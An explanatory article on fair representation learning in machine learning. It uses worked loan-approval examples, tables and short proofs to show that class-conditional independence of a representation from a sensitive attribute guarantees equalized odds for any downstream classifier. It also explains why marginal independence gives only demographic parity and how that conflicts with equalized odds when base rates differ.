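# Does making learned representations independent of a sensitive attribute given the label guarantee equalized odds downstream?

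## What do equalized odds and conditional independence require?

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that transforms data about people before it is used to train a classifier, which is a rule that predicts an unknown outcome from known facts. The aim is to keep the information that helps with prediction and remove whatever reveals a person's group, such as their sex or race, so that classifiers trained later treat the groups alike. Equalized odds is one standard for treating groups alike, and it requires a classifier to make its errors at the same rates in every group. Preventing a classifier from telling the groups apart can lead to equalized odds, but only under one of the two meanings of "telling the groups apart."

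### A loan application in two steps

A credit bureau, for example, holds records of loan applicants. Each record, X, lists details such as income, debts and payment history. The label, Y, is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if the applicant defaulted. The sensitive attribute, A, is the applicant's group, here 0 or 1. The bureau uses an encoder, usually a neural network, to turn each X into a list of numbers, Z, called the representation. It passes Z to a bank that never sees X. The bank trains its own downstream classifier, which uses Z to produce a prediction, Ŷ (1 for approve, 0 for refuse), often by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold.

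Deleting the column that holds A doesn't remove all the information about A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and point out that other columns encode the attribute redundantly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such trace reveals very little, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can identify gender quite accurately. The encoder therefore has to account for information about A in every column, and in combinations of columns that look harmless individually.

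### Four criteria from one table

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the bank's classifier sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Repayers (Y = 1) | 60 | 30 |
| Repayers approved | 48 | 24 |
| Repayers refused | 12 | 6 |
| Defaulters (Y = 0) | 40 | 70 |
| Defaulters approved | 8 | 14 |
| Defaulters refused | 32 | 56 |
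| All approved | 56 | 38 |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group whose label is positive, is 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes this problem for lending in general. In this example, we treat those outcomes as known.

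*Equalized odds*, as Hardt and colleagues define it, holds when Ŷ is independent of A given Y. With a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no prediction this comes down to two equalities, one for y = 1 and one for y = 0:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

For y = 1, the quantity is the true positive rate, the share of repayers whom the bank approves. That is 48 of 60 in group 0 and 24 of 30 in group 1, or 80% in both. For y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the bank approves. That is 8 of 40 in group 0 and 14 of 70 in group 1, or 20% in both. Because both rates are equal across the groups, the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

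When the rates differ, the equalized odds gap measures the shortfall as the larger of the two between-group differences. If the bank had approved only 18 repayers and 7 defaulters in group 1, the rates there would be 60% and 10%. These differ from group 0's rates by 20 and 10 points, so the gap would be 20 points. Conventions vary, which matters when comparing published figures. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, add the two differences and would report 30. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, take half the sum and would report 15.

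*Equal opportunity*, also from Hardt and colleagues, is a weaker condition that requires equal rates only among people with the advantaged outcome. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, while the rates for people who would default may differ. The table satisfies this condition too. In the loan example, "positive" always means repayment, but conventions vary. Barocas and colleagues warn that in credit scoring "positive" often means default, which swaps false positives and false negatives, and Madras and colleagues take Y = 0 as the advantaged outcome.

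*Demographic parity* ignores the label. It holds when Ŷ is independent of A, which means the bank approves the same share of each group. Here the bank approves 56% of group 0 and 38% of group 1, so demographic parity fails by 18 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues criticized this criterion for two reasons. First, a bank can meet it while selecting carelessly in one group. It could approve 48 repayers and 2 defaulters from group 0, and 50 people chosen at random from group 1. Both approval rates would be 50%, but a repayer would have an 80% chance of a loan in group 0 and a 50% chance in group 1. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier when the groups repay at different rates, whereas equalized odds always permits one. A bank that could foresee every repayment would approve 60 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1, which violates demographic parity.

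*Calibration within groups* conditions on the prediction rather than the outcome. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) treats a score as a set of bins, each labelled with a probability. The score is calibrated within groups if, in every bin, the share of positives in each group equals the bin's label. In the table, we can treat approval and refusal as two bins. Across both groups, 72 of the 94 approved applicants repay, so the bank might label that bin 0.77. But 86% of approved applicants repay in group 0 and 63% in group 1, so the score is not calibrated within groups. The refused bin also differs by group, with rates of 27% and 10% against 17% overall. A loan officer who noticed these differences would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently depending on their group.

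This classifier meets two of the criteria and fails the other two. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when base rates differ between groups and the classifier is imperfect. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending, was about such a conflict. Critics showed that the tool wrongly labelled African-American defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied, correctly, that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups.

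Both ideas also apply to scores. A score satisfies equalized odds if its distribution among repayers is the same in every group, and likewise among defaulters. Applying any common threshold to such a score gives a classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues use two weaker conditions, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class, which require only the average score within each class to be the same across groups.

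### Independence, with and without the label

Two quantities are independent when knowing one does not help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity when this holds among people who share the same value of the third.

The definitions so far concern the prediction Ŷ. Fair representation learning applies the same idea one step earlier, to Z. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, set two versions side by side, using the example of a disease that is more common in one group than in the other:

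- Marginal independence, written Z ⊥ A. The representation has the same distribution in every group, taken as a whole: P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) for every set S of possible values.
- Class-conditional independence, written Z ⊥ A | Y. The representation has the same distribution in every group among people with the same label: P(Z ∈ S | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1, Y = y) for every S and for each y.

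The loan table can show the difference when the representation has only two possible values. If the encoder codes each applicant as high or low, and the bank approves exactly those coded high, the table describes Z as well as Ŷ.

An applicant is equally likely to be in either group, but 56 of the 94 applicants with a high code (60%) are in group 0. The code therefore leaks information about group membership, and marginal independence fails. Among the 90 applicants who repaid, 60 (67%) are in group 0, and the share is the same among the 72 repayers with a high code, 48 of whom are in group 0. Among defaulters, the share is 36% whether or not the code is known. The code leaks nothing about group membership within each label class, so class-conditional independence holds.

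In this example, Z predicts A overall only because the base rates differ. The code tracks repayment, which is more common in group 0. So a test that recovers A from Z is not by itself evidence against class-conditional independence. It matters whether the test was run on everybody together or separately within each label.

Real representations may have hundreds of coordinates, and both conditions apply to the coordinates jointly, so checking each coordinate separately is not enough. Suppose two coordinates are each a fair coin flip, but the flips always agree in group 0 and always disagree in group 1. The two coordinates together determine the group, even though neither alone helps predict it.

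### Where the idea came from

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace these criteria to American educational and employment testing after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Richard Darlington considered a condition under which group and test score are uncorrelated after controlling for the outcome. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick examined equal true positive and true negative rates together, a condition now called equalized odds. The closest precursor to class-conditional independence is Janice Scheuneman's 1979 definition of an unbiased exam question as one that people of the same ability have the same chance of answering correctly, whatever their group. Exam questions correspond to a classifier's input features, so this definition imposes conditional independence on the inputs, though only on one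 input at a time.

Later work treated the representation as a product for other people to use. In 2011 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a scheme in which an impartial party maps individuals to an intermediate representation, and several vendors then build whatever classifiers they want from it. The scheme required someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it had no procedure for people outside the original dataset. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed learning the mapping from data. Their encoder assigns each person probabilistically to a small set of "prototypes". Training aims to have the two groups land on each prototype equally often, while the prototypes still allow a good reconstruction of the original record and predict the label well. The researchers called the result sanitized and said anyone could use it "to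 turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier" by feeding the classifier the sanitized data.

In 2013, Zemel and colleagues defined group fairness as demographic parity and required their prototypes to satisfy marginal independence, a condition that doesn't involve the label. Equalized odds entered machine learning under that name three years later, when Hardt and colleagues enforced it by adjusting a finished classifier's outputs separately for each group. Madras and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a representation with equalized odds as the goal, which required using the label.

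Marginal independence has nevertheless remained the more common target, as Parikh and colleagues observe. Recent work supports this observation, as the main formal guarantees in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *FairSplit* (2026) are both for demographic parity.

### Guarding against classifiers that do not exist yet

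The bank could check its own classifier, but a data owner may still want to settle this in advance. Madras and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where one company owns the data and another, the prediction vendor, makes money from accurate predictions. The vendor has no particular reason to care about error rates by group, and the owner controls only the form in which it releases the data, not what the vendor trains.

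The argument has grown stronger as more people build on shared models. Luo and colleagues note that other people now build text classifiers on general-purpose representations from language models such as BERT and GPT-4, for tasks the producer may never hear about. *FairNVT* (2026), which deals with image and text models, gives the same reason for cleaning embeddings (representations): sensitive information left in them can make later uses less fair. Similarly, for tabular data, the experimenters in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) train logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees separately on embeddings from one model.

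How strong the guarantee must be depends on whom the owner is worried about. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of user.

A malicious user wants to discriminate and doesn't mind losing accuracy, so a representation is safe from that user only if *every* classifier built on it is fair. An accuracy-seeking user wants the fewest errors, so it is enough that every error-minimizing classifier built on the representation is fair. For a fairness-seeking user, it is enough that at least one fair classifier with tolerably small error exists.

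A guarantee that holds for every classifier protects against the accuracy-seeking user as well as the malicious one. The representation may still be useless to the fairness-seeking user. For example, an encoder that gives all applicants the same code meets this guarantee, but its output contains no information about them.

The two-code representation does better. A malicious bank that sees only these codes has four fixed rules to choose from: approve the high codes, approve the low codes, approve everyone or approve no one. The first approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The second reverses those figures in both groups, and the last two treat everyone the same. None of the four creates a gap in error rates between the groups.

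The claim under examination is that if Z ⊥ A | Y, then Ŷ ⊥ A | Y for every downstream classifier that reads only Z, regardless of who trains it or why. This assumes that the independence is exact, that the classifier is judged on the same label Y that the encoder's independence was conditioned on, that the population is the same, and that the classifier has no other information about the applicant.

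## Why does exact conditional independence give equalized odds?

A classifier that uses only Z can't distinguish between two people with the same Z, so the bank can only choose which values of Z to approve. If repayers in both groups have the same mix of Z values, the bank approves the same share of repayers in each group, whichever values it chooses. The same is true of defaulters.

### An encoder with three codes

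Suppose the bureau's encoder gives each applicant a code of 0, 1 or 2. The two groups are the same size, and the base rates are again 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1. The codes have these probabilities:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers, in either group | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Defaulters, in either group | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each row holds for both groups, so Z is class-conditionally independent of A. Three codes allow eight yes-or-no rules, one for each set of codes that the bank might approve:

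| Codes approved | True positive rate, both groups | False positive rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Every rate is a sum along one row of the first table. For example, approving everyone with a code of at least 1 gives a true positive rate of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Some of these rules are terrible, such as approving only code 0, which means lending to 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers. But even that rule has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, and the equalized odds gap is zero in all eight rows.

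### The proof

Let h be any downstream classifier, so that Ŷ = h(Z).

1. Let S be the set of values that h approves, S = {z : h(z) = 1}. The prediction is positive exactly when Z falls in S.
2. For any group a and label y, it follows that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = y).
3. Class-conditional independence means that the right-hand side is the same for every group, whatever S is. So the left-hand side is too.
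4. With y = 1 this gives equal true positive rates, and with y = 0 it gives equal false positive rates. Together they are equalized odds.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston et al., 2019) proves this claim as Proposition 3.1, using total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event). The proof first shows that applying a classifier can't increase this distance. Before classification, the distance is the largest difference over all sets of Z values, while afterwards it is the largest difference over just two of those sets, the values that are approved and the values that are refused. So if the groups are at distance zero within each label class before classification, they are still at distance zero after it. This proof is longer than the exact case needs, but it also gives a bound when the distance is small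 rather than zero.

Information theory gives another way to derive the guarantee. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. By the data-processing inequality, no processing of Z can increase the information it carries about A. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) uses this to prove that any algorithm run on a marginally independent representation satisfies demographic parity. For equalized odds, *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (Song, Kalluri and colleagues, 2019) uses the mutual information between Z and A given Y, to get a condition that covers any classifier over Z. This quantity is a weighted average of the information Z carries about A within each label class. Neither class's information can be negative, so the average is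 zero only if Z reveals nothing about A in either class.

The argument also holds with more than two groups or labels, and with predictions other than yes or no. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls the general condition "separation" and treats equalized odds as the binary case. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) allows labels with several values and states the conclusion for "every measurable downstream predictor". "Measurable" excludes only rules so irregular that the approved set has no well-defined probability.

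Parikh and colleagues assume an encoder that never receives A, but the proof works for any encoder because it depends only on the resulting distribution of Z. In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) let the encoder use both the person's group and random numbers. To equalize false positive rates, they rank the people in each group by their probability of a positive label, then cut both rankings into bands so that each band holds the same share of one group's negatives as of the other's. Any classifier on this representation approves some bands and refuses the rest. Its false positive rate is the sum of the shares in the approved bands, which is the same in both groups. The true positive rates can still differ, because this construction aligns only the negatives.

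### Scores and coin flips

Many classifiers compute a score before making a decision. A score computed from Z falls in a given range exactly when Z falls in a corresponding set, so the four steps apply to scores as well. By Proposition 3 of Parikh and colleagues, if Z is independent of the sensitive attribute given the label, then so is the score, and so is any decision made by applying one threshold to everyone.

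Randomized rules are also safe if the randomness ignores the group. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, model the downstream user this way. For a person with representation z, h(z) is a probability, and a coin with that probability of heads decides the prediction. When Z has finitely many values, the approval rate in group a and class y is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Σ h(z) · P(Z = z | A = a, Y = y),

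where the sum runs over all values z. Conditional independence makes the last factor the same in every group, so the sum is too. Suppose the bank always approves code 2, flips a fair coin for code 1 and always refuses code 0. It approves 0.6 + 0.15 = 75% of repayers and 0.1 + 0.15 = 25% of defaulters in both groups. None of the eight fixed rules has these rates, but there is still no gap.

A rule can violate equalized odds if its randomization depends on the group, as an example from Agarwal and Deshpande shows. Everyone with a positive label, in either group, has the same feature value. The rule approves people with this value half the time in the advantaged group and always in the disadvantaged group, so the true positive rates are 50% and 100%. Since the feature doesn't distinguish between the groups' positives, the whole gap comes from the randomization. Agarwal and Deshpande use the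 example to show that randomizing can help with demographic parity, which this rule meets with an error rate of 3/8, against 1/2 for the best deterministic rule that meets it.

### If every classifier is fair, Z is conditionally independent

Agarwal and Deshpande call a representation fair when every classifier over it is fair. Lechner and colleagues set the same standard for a malicious user. For equalized odds, this requirement is equivalent to class-conditional independence. The proof above covers one direction, and the proof of the other is just as short.

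If every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds, then for every set S of Z values, so does the classifier that approves exactly the values in S. Its true positive rate in group a is P(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = 1), and its false positive rate is P(Z ∈ S | A = a, Y = 0), so both probabilities are the same in every group. Because this holds for every S, Z has the same distribution in every group within each label class, which is the definition of class-conditional independence.

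So a data owner who wants to guarantee equalized odds for every possible classifier needs exact conditional independence. If any set of values of Z is more common among one group's repayers than among the other's, a bank can approve only the applicants with those values, and the two groups' repayers will then have different approval rates.

Checking only some classifiers can be enough. With three codes, we can check just the rule that approves codes 1 and 2 and the rule that approves only code 2. Their rates determine the probability of each code, so if both rules have equal rates across groups, all eight possible rules do. When Z is a single number, checking every threshold is enough. When Z has many coordinates, checking thresholds on each coordinate separately can miss a difference that appears only in combinations. Checking thresholds on every weighted sum of the coordinates would reveal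 any difference, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, but there are infinitely many weighted sums.

### One fair classifier proves nothing about Z

The worst possible representation is Z = A, which contains only the person's group. A bank that uses it but refuses everyone still satisfies equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates are zero in both groups.

Even a useful classifier can satisfy equalized odds when class-conditional independence fails. Suppose repayers in group 1 of the running example instead have codes 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and everything else stays the same. Class-conditional independence now fails, but a bank that approves codes of at least 1 still approves 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups. This is also the most accurate rule available on the altered codes, with an error rate of 26.5%, so an auditor who tested only the bank's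 most accurate classifier would find no gap. If defaults later became more expensive and the bank started approving only code 2, it would approve 60% of repayers in group 0 and 30% in group 1.

Lechner and colleagues prove that if a representation permits a fair and reasonably accurate classifier, it still does after someone adds any feature, even A itself, because the user can ignore the addition. A fair classifier on Z can therefore exist even when Z completely reveals the group. They also prove that adding a feature can never reduce the largest gap a malicious user can produce, and may increase it.

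### What the codes still reveal about the group

Like the earlier two-code representation, the original three codes still help to predict A overall. Mixing repayers and defaulters in the proportions of each group gives:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the code in group 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the code in group 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Chance that someone with the code is in group 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.615 |

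An applicant in group 0 has code 2 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, compared with 0.25 in group 1. Because the groups are the same size, an applicant with code 2 is in group 0 with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.25) = 0.615.

Parikh and colleagues write each group's distribution of Z as a mixture of its positives and negatives, which gives the size of this leakage. When Z has the same distribution in both groups within each label class, the difference between the first two rows is

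P(Z = z | A = 0) − P(Z = z | A = 1) = (π₀ − π₁) · (P(Z = z | Y = 1) − P(Z = z | Y = 0)),

where π₀ and π₁ are the base rates. For code 2 this is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. For code 1 it is zero, because that code is equally common among repayers and defaulters. The overall leakage is the product of the base-rate difference and the information that the code carries about repayment. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the codes are useless for predicting repayment.

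Shen and colleagues connect total variation distance to how well anyone could guess the group from the code. They measure this with balanced accuracy, the average of the shares guessed correctly in each group. The best achievable balanced accuracy is one half plus half the distance. Here the overall distance is 0.15, so the maximum is 57.5%. Within each label class the distance is zero, so the maximum is 50%. Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because two thirds of repayers are in group 0, so always guessing "group 0" for repayers is right 67% of the time without looking at the code. The ordinary accuracy of a probe run within a label class therefore needs to be compared with the baseline for that class.

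If the bank approves applicants with codes of at least 1, it approves 70% of group 0 and 55% of group 1, so it falls short of demographic parity by 15 points. This gap is the base-rate difference, 0.3, multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, 0.9 − 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove that under class-conditional independence the gap in approval rates cannot exceed the base-rate difference, which is the gap a perfect classifier would produce. Approved applicants also have a different chance of repaying in each group, which is one of the drawbacks of this approach.

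### The premises

The guarantee needs five things to be true.

| Premise | What can happen without it | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Within each label class, Z is exactly independent of A | At least one classifier has a gap | *How large can the gap be when independence is only approximate?* and *How are such representations trained, and why does the attribute often survive?* |
| Every group has members in every label class | An error rate is undefined, or covers people on whom nobody checked the independence | *Does the guarantee survive a change of population?* |
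| The classifier uses only Z, plus any randomness that ignores A | Other information brings the group back in | *What if the downstream label is different or wrong, or other inputs are added?* |
| The label that defines the errors is the label that defined the independence | The groups can differ within the new label's classes | *What if the downstream label is different or wrong, or other inputs are added?* |
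| Within each label class and group, Z has the same distribution in use as when the independence was established | The groups' distributions can drift apart | *Does the guarantee survive a change of population?* |

Exact conditional independence is a property of the population, not of a sample. Shi and colleagues point out that dependence in a finite sample is generally not zero. Suppose the population true positive rate is 90% in both groups, and an auditor measures it on 60 repayers from group 0 and 30 from group 1. The standard error of the difference is almost 7 percentage points, so a measured gap of that size wouldn't contradict the proof, and a measured gap of zero wouldn't confirm exact independence.

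**Coverage**, the condition that every combination of group and label has positive probability, is easy to overlook because most papers assume it in their set-up. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), for example, assumes it in a theorem on when a deterministic classifier attains equalized odds. If nobody in group 1 repays, that group has no true positive rate to compare. Lechner and colleagues set the missing error rate to zero by convention. A bank that wrongly refuses 10% of group 0's repayers would then appear to treat the groups differently, even though group 1 has no repayers.

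The requirement of **using only Z** applies when the rule makes a prediction. During training, the bank may know every past applicant's group and may even search deliberately for the most discriminatory rule. Any rule it finds will still satisfy equalized odds as long as the rule takes only Z as input. This guarantee no longer holds if the rule also takes the group. For example, if the bank approved codes of at least 1 in group 0 but only code 2 in group 1, the true positive rates would be 90% and 60%, and the false positive rates 40% and 10%.

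Step 3 of the proof works only if the condition on Z and the error rates use the same label. Kairouz and colleagues note that an equalized odds guarantee therefore holds only for a specific target. If the bureau's codes are independent of group among people who repaid a loan and among people who didn't, they may still depend on group among people who will make an insurance claim or among those who won't. Demographic parity compares approval rates, and the difference between those rates doesn't depend on what the bank is trying to predict, so Luo and colleagues can define a fair representation by a limit that holds for every downstream model and task.

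Equalized odds also depends on **the population**. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) defines it "under a distribution over (X,A,Y)", so the same classifier can satisfy it in one city and violate it in another. A change in base rates alone doesn't break it, because the four steps don't use the base rates. If group 1's repayment rate rose from 30% to 50% while the codes kept the same distribution among repayers and among defaulters, a bank that approves codes of at least 1 would still approve 90% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups.

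## Is it enough to remove the attribute without conditioning on the label?

Removing the attribute without conditioning on the label is not enough for equalized odds. If the representation Z has the same distribution in both groups overall, every classifier that uses only Z approves the two groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity. The error rates can still differ, and they must differ when the base rates are unequal, unless the predictions are unrelated to the label within each group.

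Much debiasing work still aims at marginal independence. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) report that most algorithms train the encoder against an adversary, a second model trained to predict the group from Z. An adversary that receives only Z, and not the label, pushes the encoder to make the overall distribution of Z similar across groups. One reason this target is popular, according to *Classification*, is that it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically and in code.

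The earlier four-step proof, with the label deleted, shows that marginal independence gives demographic parity.

### Why parity and equalized odds conflict

Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. A group's approval rate is a mixture of the two, weighted by its base rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = π_a · TPR_a + (1 − π_a) · FPR_a.

Suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups share one TPR and one FPR. Subtracting group 1's equation from group 0's gives

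P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = (π₀ − π₁) · (TPR − FPR).

McNamara (2019) proves this identity in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. Demographic parity makes the left-hand side zero, so one of the factors on the right must be zero. If the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR. Repayers and defaulters then have the same chance of approval, so the prediction carries no information about repayment.

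The formula for overall leakage implies the same for the representation. When base rates differ, codes that are independent of the sensitive attribute both overall and given the label are useless for predicting repayment, so a bureau that wants useful codes has to choose one kind of independence.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, consider a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. A third of its 6,000 applicants with long work experience repay on time, as do 10% of its 2,000 young applicants. A rule that selects 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups satisfies equalized odds, but it selects 43% of the experienced applicants and 34% of the young ones. To select 30% of each group while still selecting 70% of repayers, the bank would have to select 10% of the experienced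 defaulters and 26% of the young ones, which violates equalized odds. The only way to select 30% of each group and keep equalized odds is to select 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, which is no better than choosing at random.

They also show the conflict geometrically by plotting each group's TPR against its FPR at a fixed approval rate q. The mixture equation restricts each group to a straight line whose slope depends on its base rate. If two groups have different base rates, their lines cross only where TPR and FPR both equal q.

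This argument requires a label with only two values. With more classes, a predictive code can satisfy both kinds of independence even when the base rates differ, although Parikh and colleagues state that the conflict persists whenever they do. Suppose the label is low, middle or high income, in proportions of 30%, 40% and 30% in group 0 and 40%, 20% and 40% in group 1. An encoder gives a high code to 20% of low earners, 50% of middle earners and 80% of high earners, whatever their group. Half of each group then gets a high code, so both kinds of independence hold, and the code still predicts income. Such cases require the differences in proportions to cancel exactly.

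### What parity costs in errors

Demographic parity also limits accuracy. Let e₀ and e₁ be the error rates in the two groups, and let q be the approval rate they share. If a group's base rate is above q, the bank has fewer approvals to give than there are repayers, so it must refuse at least π_a − q of the group wrongly. If the base rate is below q, the bank must approve at least q − π_a of the group wrongly. Either way e_a ≥ |π_a − q|, and adding the two groups gives

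e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − q| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

Zhao and Gordon prove this bound for every encoder and every classifier. The bound implies that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference. It weights both groups equally, whatever their size, so a small group can have a high error rate even when the overall rate is low. If a parity gap of Δ remains, the sum of the two groups' error rates can fall below the base-rate difference by at most Δ. Parikh and colleagues ran 2,040 evaluations, and none fell below this relaxed bound.

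Take the running example, with base rates of 60% and 30%, and require the bank to approve 45% of each group. Even a bank that could foresee every repayment could do no better than this:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Repayers approved | 45 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| Defaulters approved | 0 of 40 | 15 of 70 |
| Wrong decisions | 15 | 15 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 100% |
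| False positive rate | 0% | 21% |

The two groups' error rates add up to 30%, which is the difference in base rates, so no rule that satisfies parity can have a smaller sum. The true positive rates differ by 25 points because the rule refuses loans to a quarter of the people in group 0 who would have repaid and to none of those in group 1. The false positive rates differ by about 21 points.

Choosing a different approval rate moves the errors around without removing them. The most accurate rules at three approval rates compare as follows:

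| Approval rate in both groups | Errors, group 0 | Errors, group 1 | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 50 points | 0 |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 25 points | 21 points |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 0 | 43 points |

At a 60% approval rate, the bank approves every repayer in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity as well as parity and violates equalized odds only among the defaulters. If group 1 made up only a tenth of the applicants, the overall error rate at that setting would be 3%, although 30% of group 1 would get the wrong decision. Among these most accurate rules, the equalized odds gap is smallest, at about 23 points, when the approval rate is 46%. A bank could close the gap by approving a random 45% of each group, but it would then be wrong about 51% of group 0 and 48% of group 1.

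Suppose the bureau makes these decisions itself and passes on only a code, high for the people it approves and low for the rest. The code is exactly independent of group, since 45 people in each group have a high code. A probe (a fresh model trained to guess the group from Z) would do no better than chance on everyone together. Among repayers, though, all 15 people with a low code are in group 0. A probe's best balanced accuracy is 62.5% among repayers and about 61% among defaulters. The three-code representation leaked group information overall but not within the label classes.

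To produce such a code, the encoder has to treat similar people differently. It gives a low code to some repayers in group 0 and a high code to every repayer in group 1. Parikh and colleagues raise the same objection about medical models, which may have to treat similar patients differently by group to make the overall distributions match.

### When the base rates are equal

The conflict disappears if A and Y are independent, which for a yes-or-no label means that the groups have equal base rates. The overall leakage that class-conditional independence permits is proportional to the difference in base rates, so it is zero in this case. Class-conditional independence then implies marginal independence, and a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity.

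Even with equal base rates, marginal independence doesn't guarantee equalized odds. Suppose half of each group repays. The bureau's code is high for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 0, but for 60% and 40% in group 1. Half of each group has a high code, so marginal independence holds, yet if a bank approves the high codes, both error rates differ by 20 points between the groups. This could easily happen without ill intent. *Classification* points out that a company may have much more training data on one group and so make fewer mistakes there.

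Equal base rates matter in practice because researchers sometimes resample their data to create them. With the three-code encoder, a bank that approves codes of at least 1 has a parity gap of 15 points in the original population. If a tester draws 50 repayers and 50 defaulters from each group, the codes 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 in both groups. The same bank then approves 65% of each group, so the parity gap is zero, and an overall probe can no longer detect the group. The lower bound on errors is also zero on this test set, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy parity would sacrifice in the original population.

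A balanced test can therefore make the two kinds of independence look interchangeable. Parikh and colleagues trained both kinds of representation on balanced data and found parity gaps of 0.02 for the marginal and 0.01 for the class-conditional. The gaps grew to 0.19 and 0.32, respectively, when the base rates in the test data diverged. Probing separately among repayers and defaulters avoids the problem, because resampling leaves the codes within each class unchanged.

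### When labels are missing or parity is the goal

A data owner may have no labels to condition on. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) considers a credit bureau that cleans data for a bank, where only the bank knows who repaid its loans. The bureau can't align the groups among repayers without knowing who repaid, but it can align the groups overall. The bureau's guarantee then applies to any later task.

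The bureau can also calculate an upper bound on the parity gap. If b is the lowest balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) anyone can achieve when guessing the group from Z, then no decision based on Z can have a parity gap above 1 − 2b. With b at 45%, for example, the gap is at most 10 points. If the bureau had the labels, it could make the same calculation separately for repayers and defaulters, as McNamara (2019) notes in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, and so bound the gaps in the true and false positive rates.

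This protection also burdens banks that mean well, because the restrictions that stop a hostile user from discriminating apply to every user. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) call this the "cost of mistrust" in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal independence over class-conditional independence, but they acknowledge that marginal independence can help when labels are unavailable for the population where the model will be used.

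Labels may also be available but untrustworthy. Bargh and colleagues contrast loan repayment, where the record shows what the borrower did, with hiring, where the label may be an earlier human decision. McNamara's example is profiling, which can distort recorded reoffending trends for the populations it targets. Equalizing error rates against such labels may preserve the original unfairness. The bound on errors also matters less, because some of the "errors" that parity requires may correct wrong labels.

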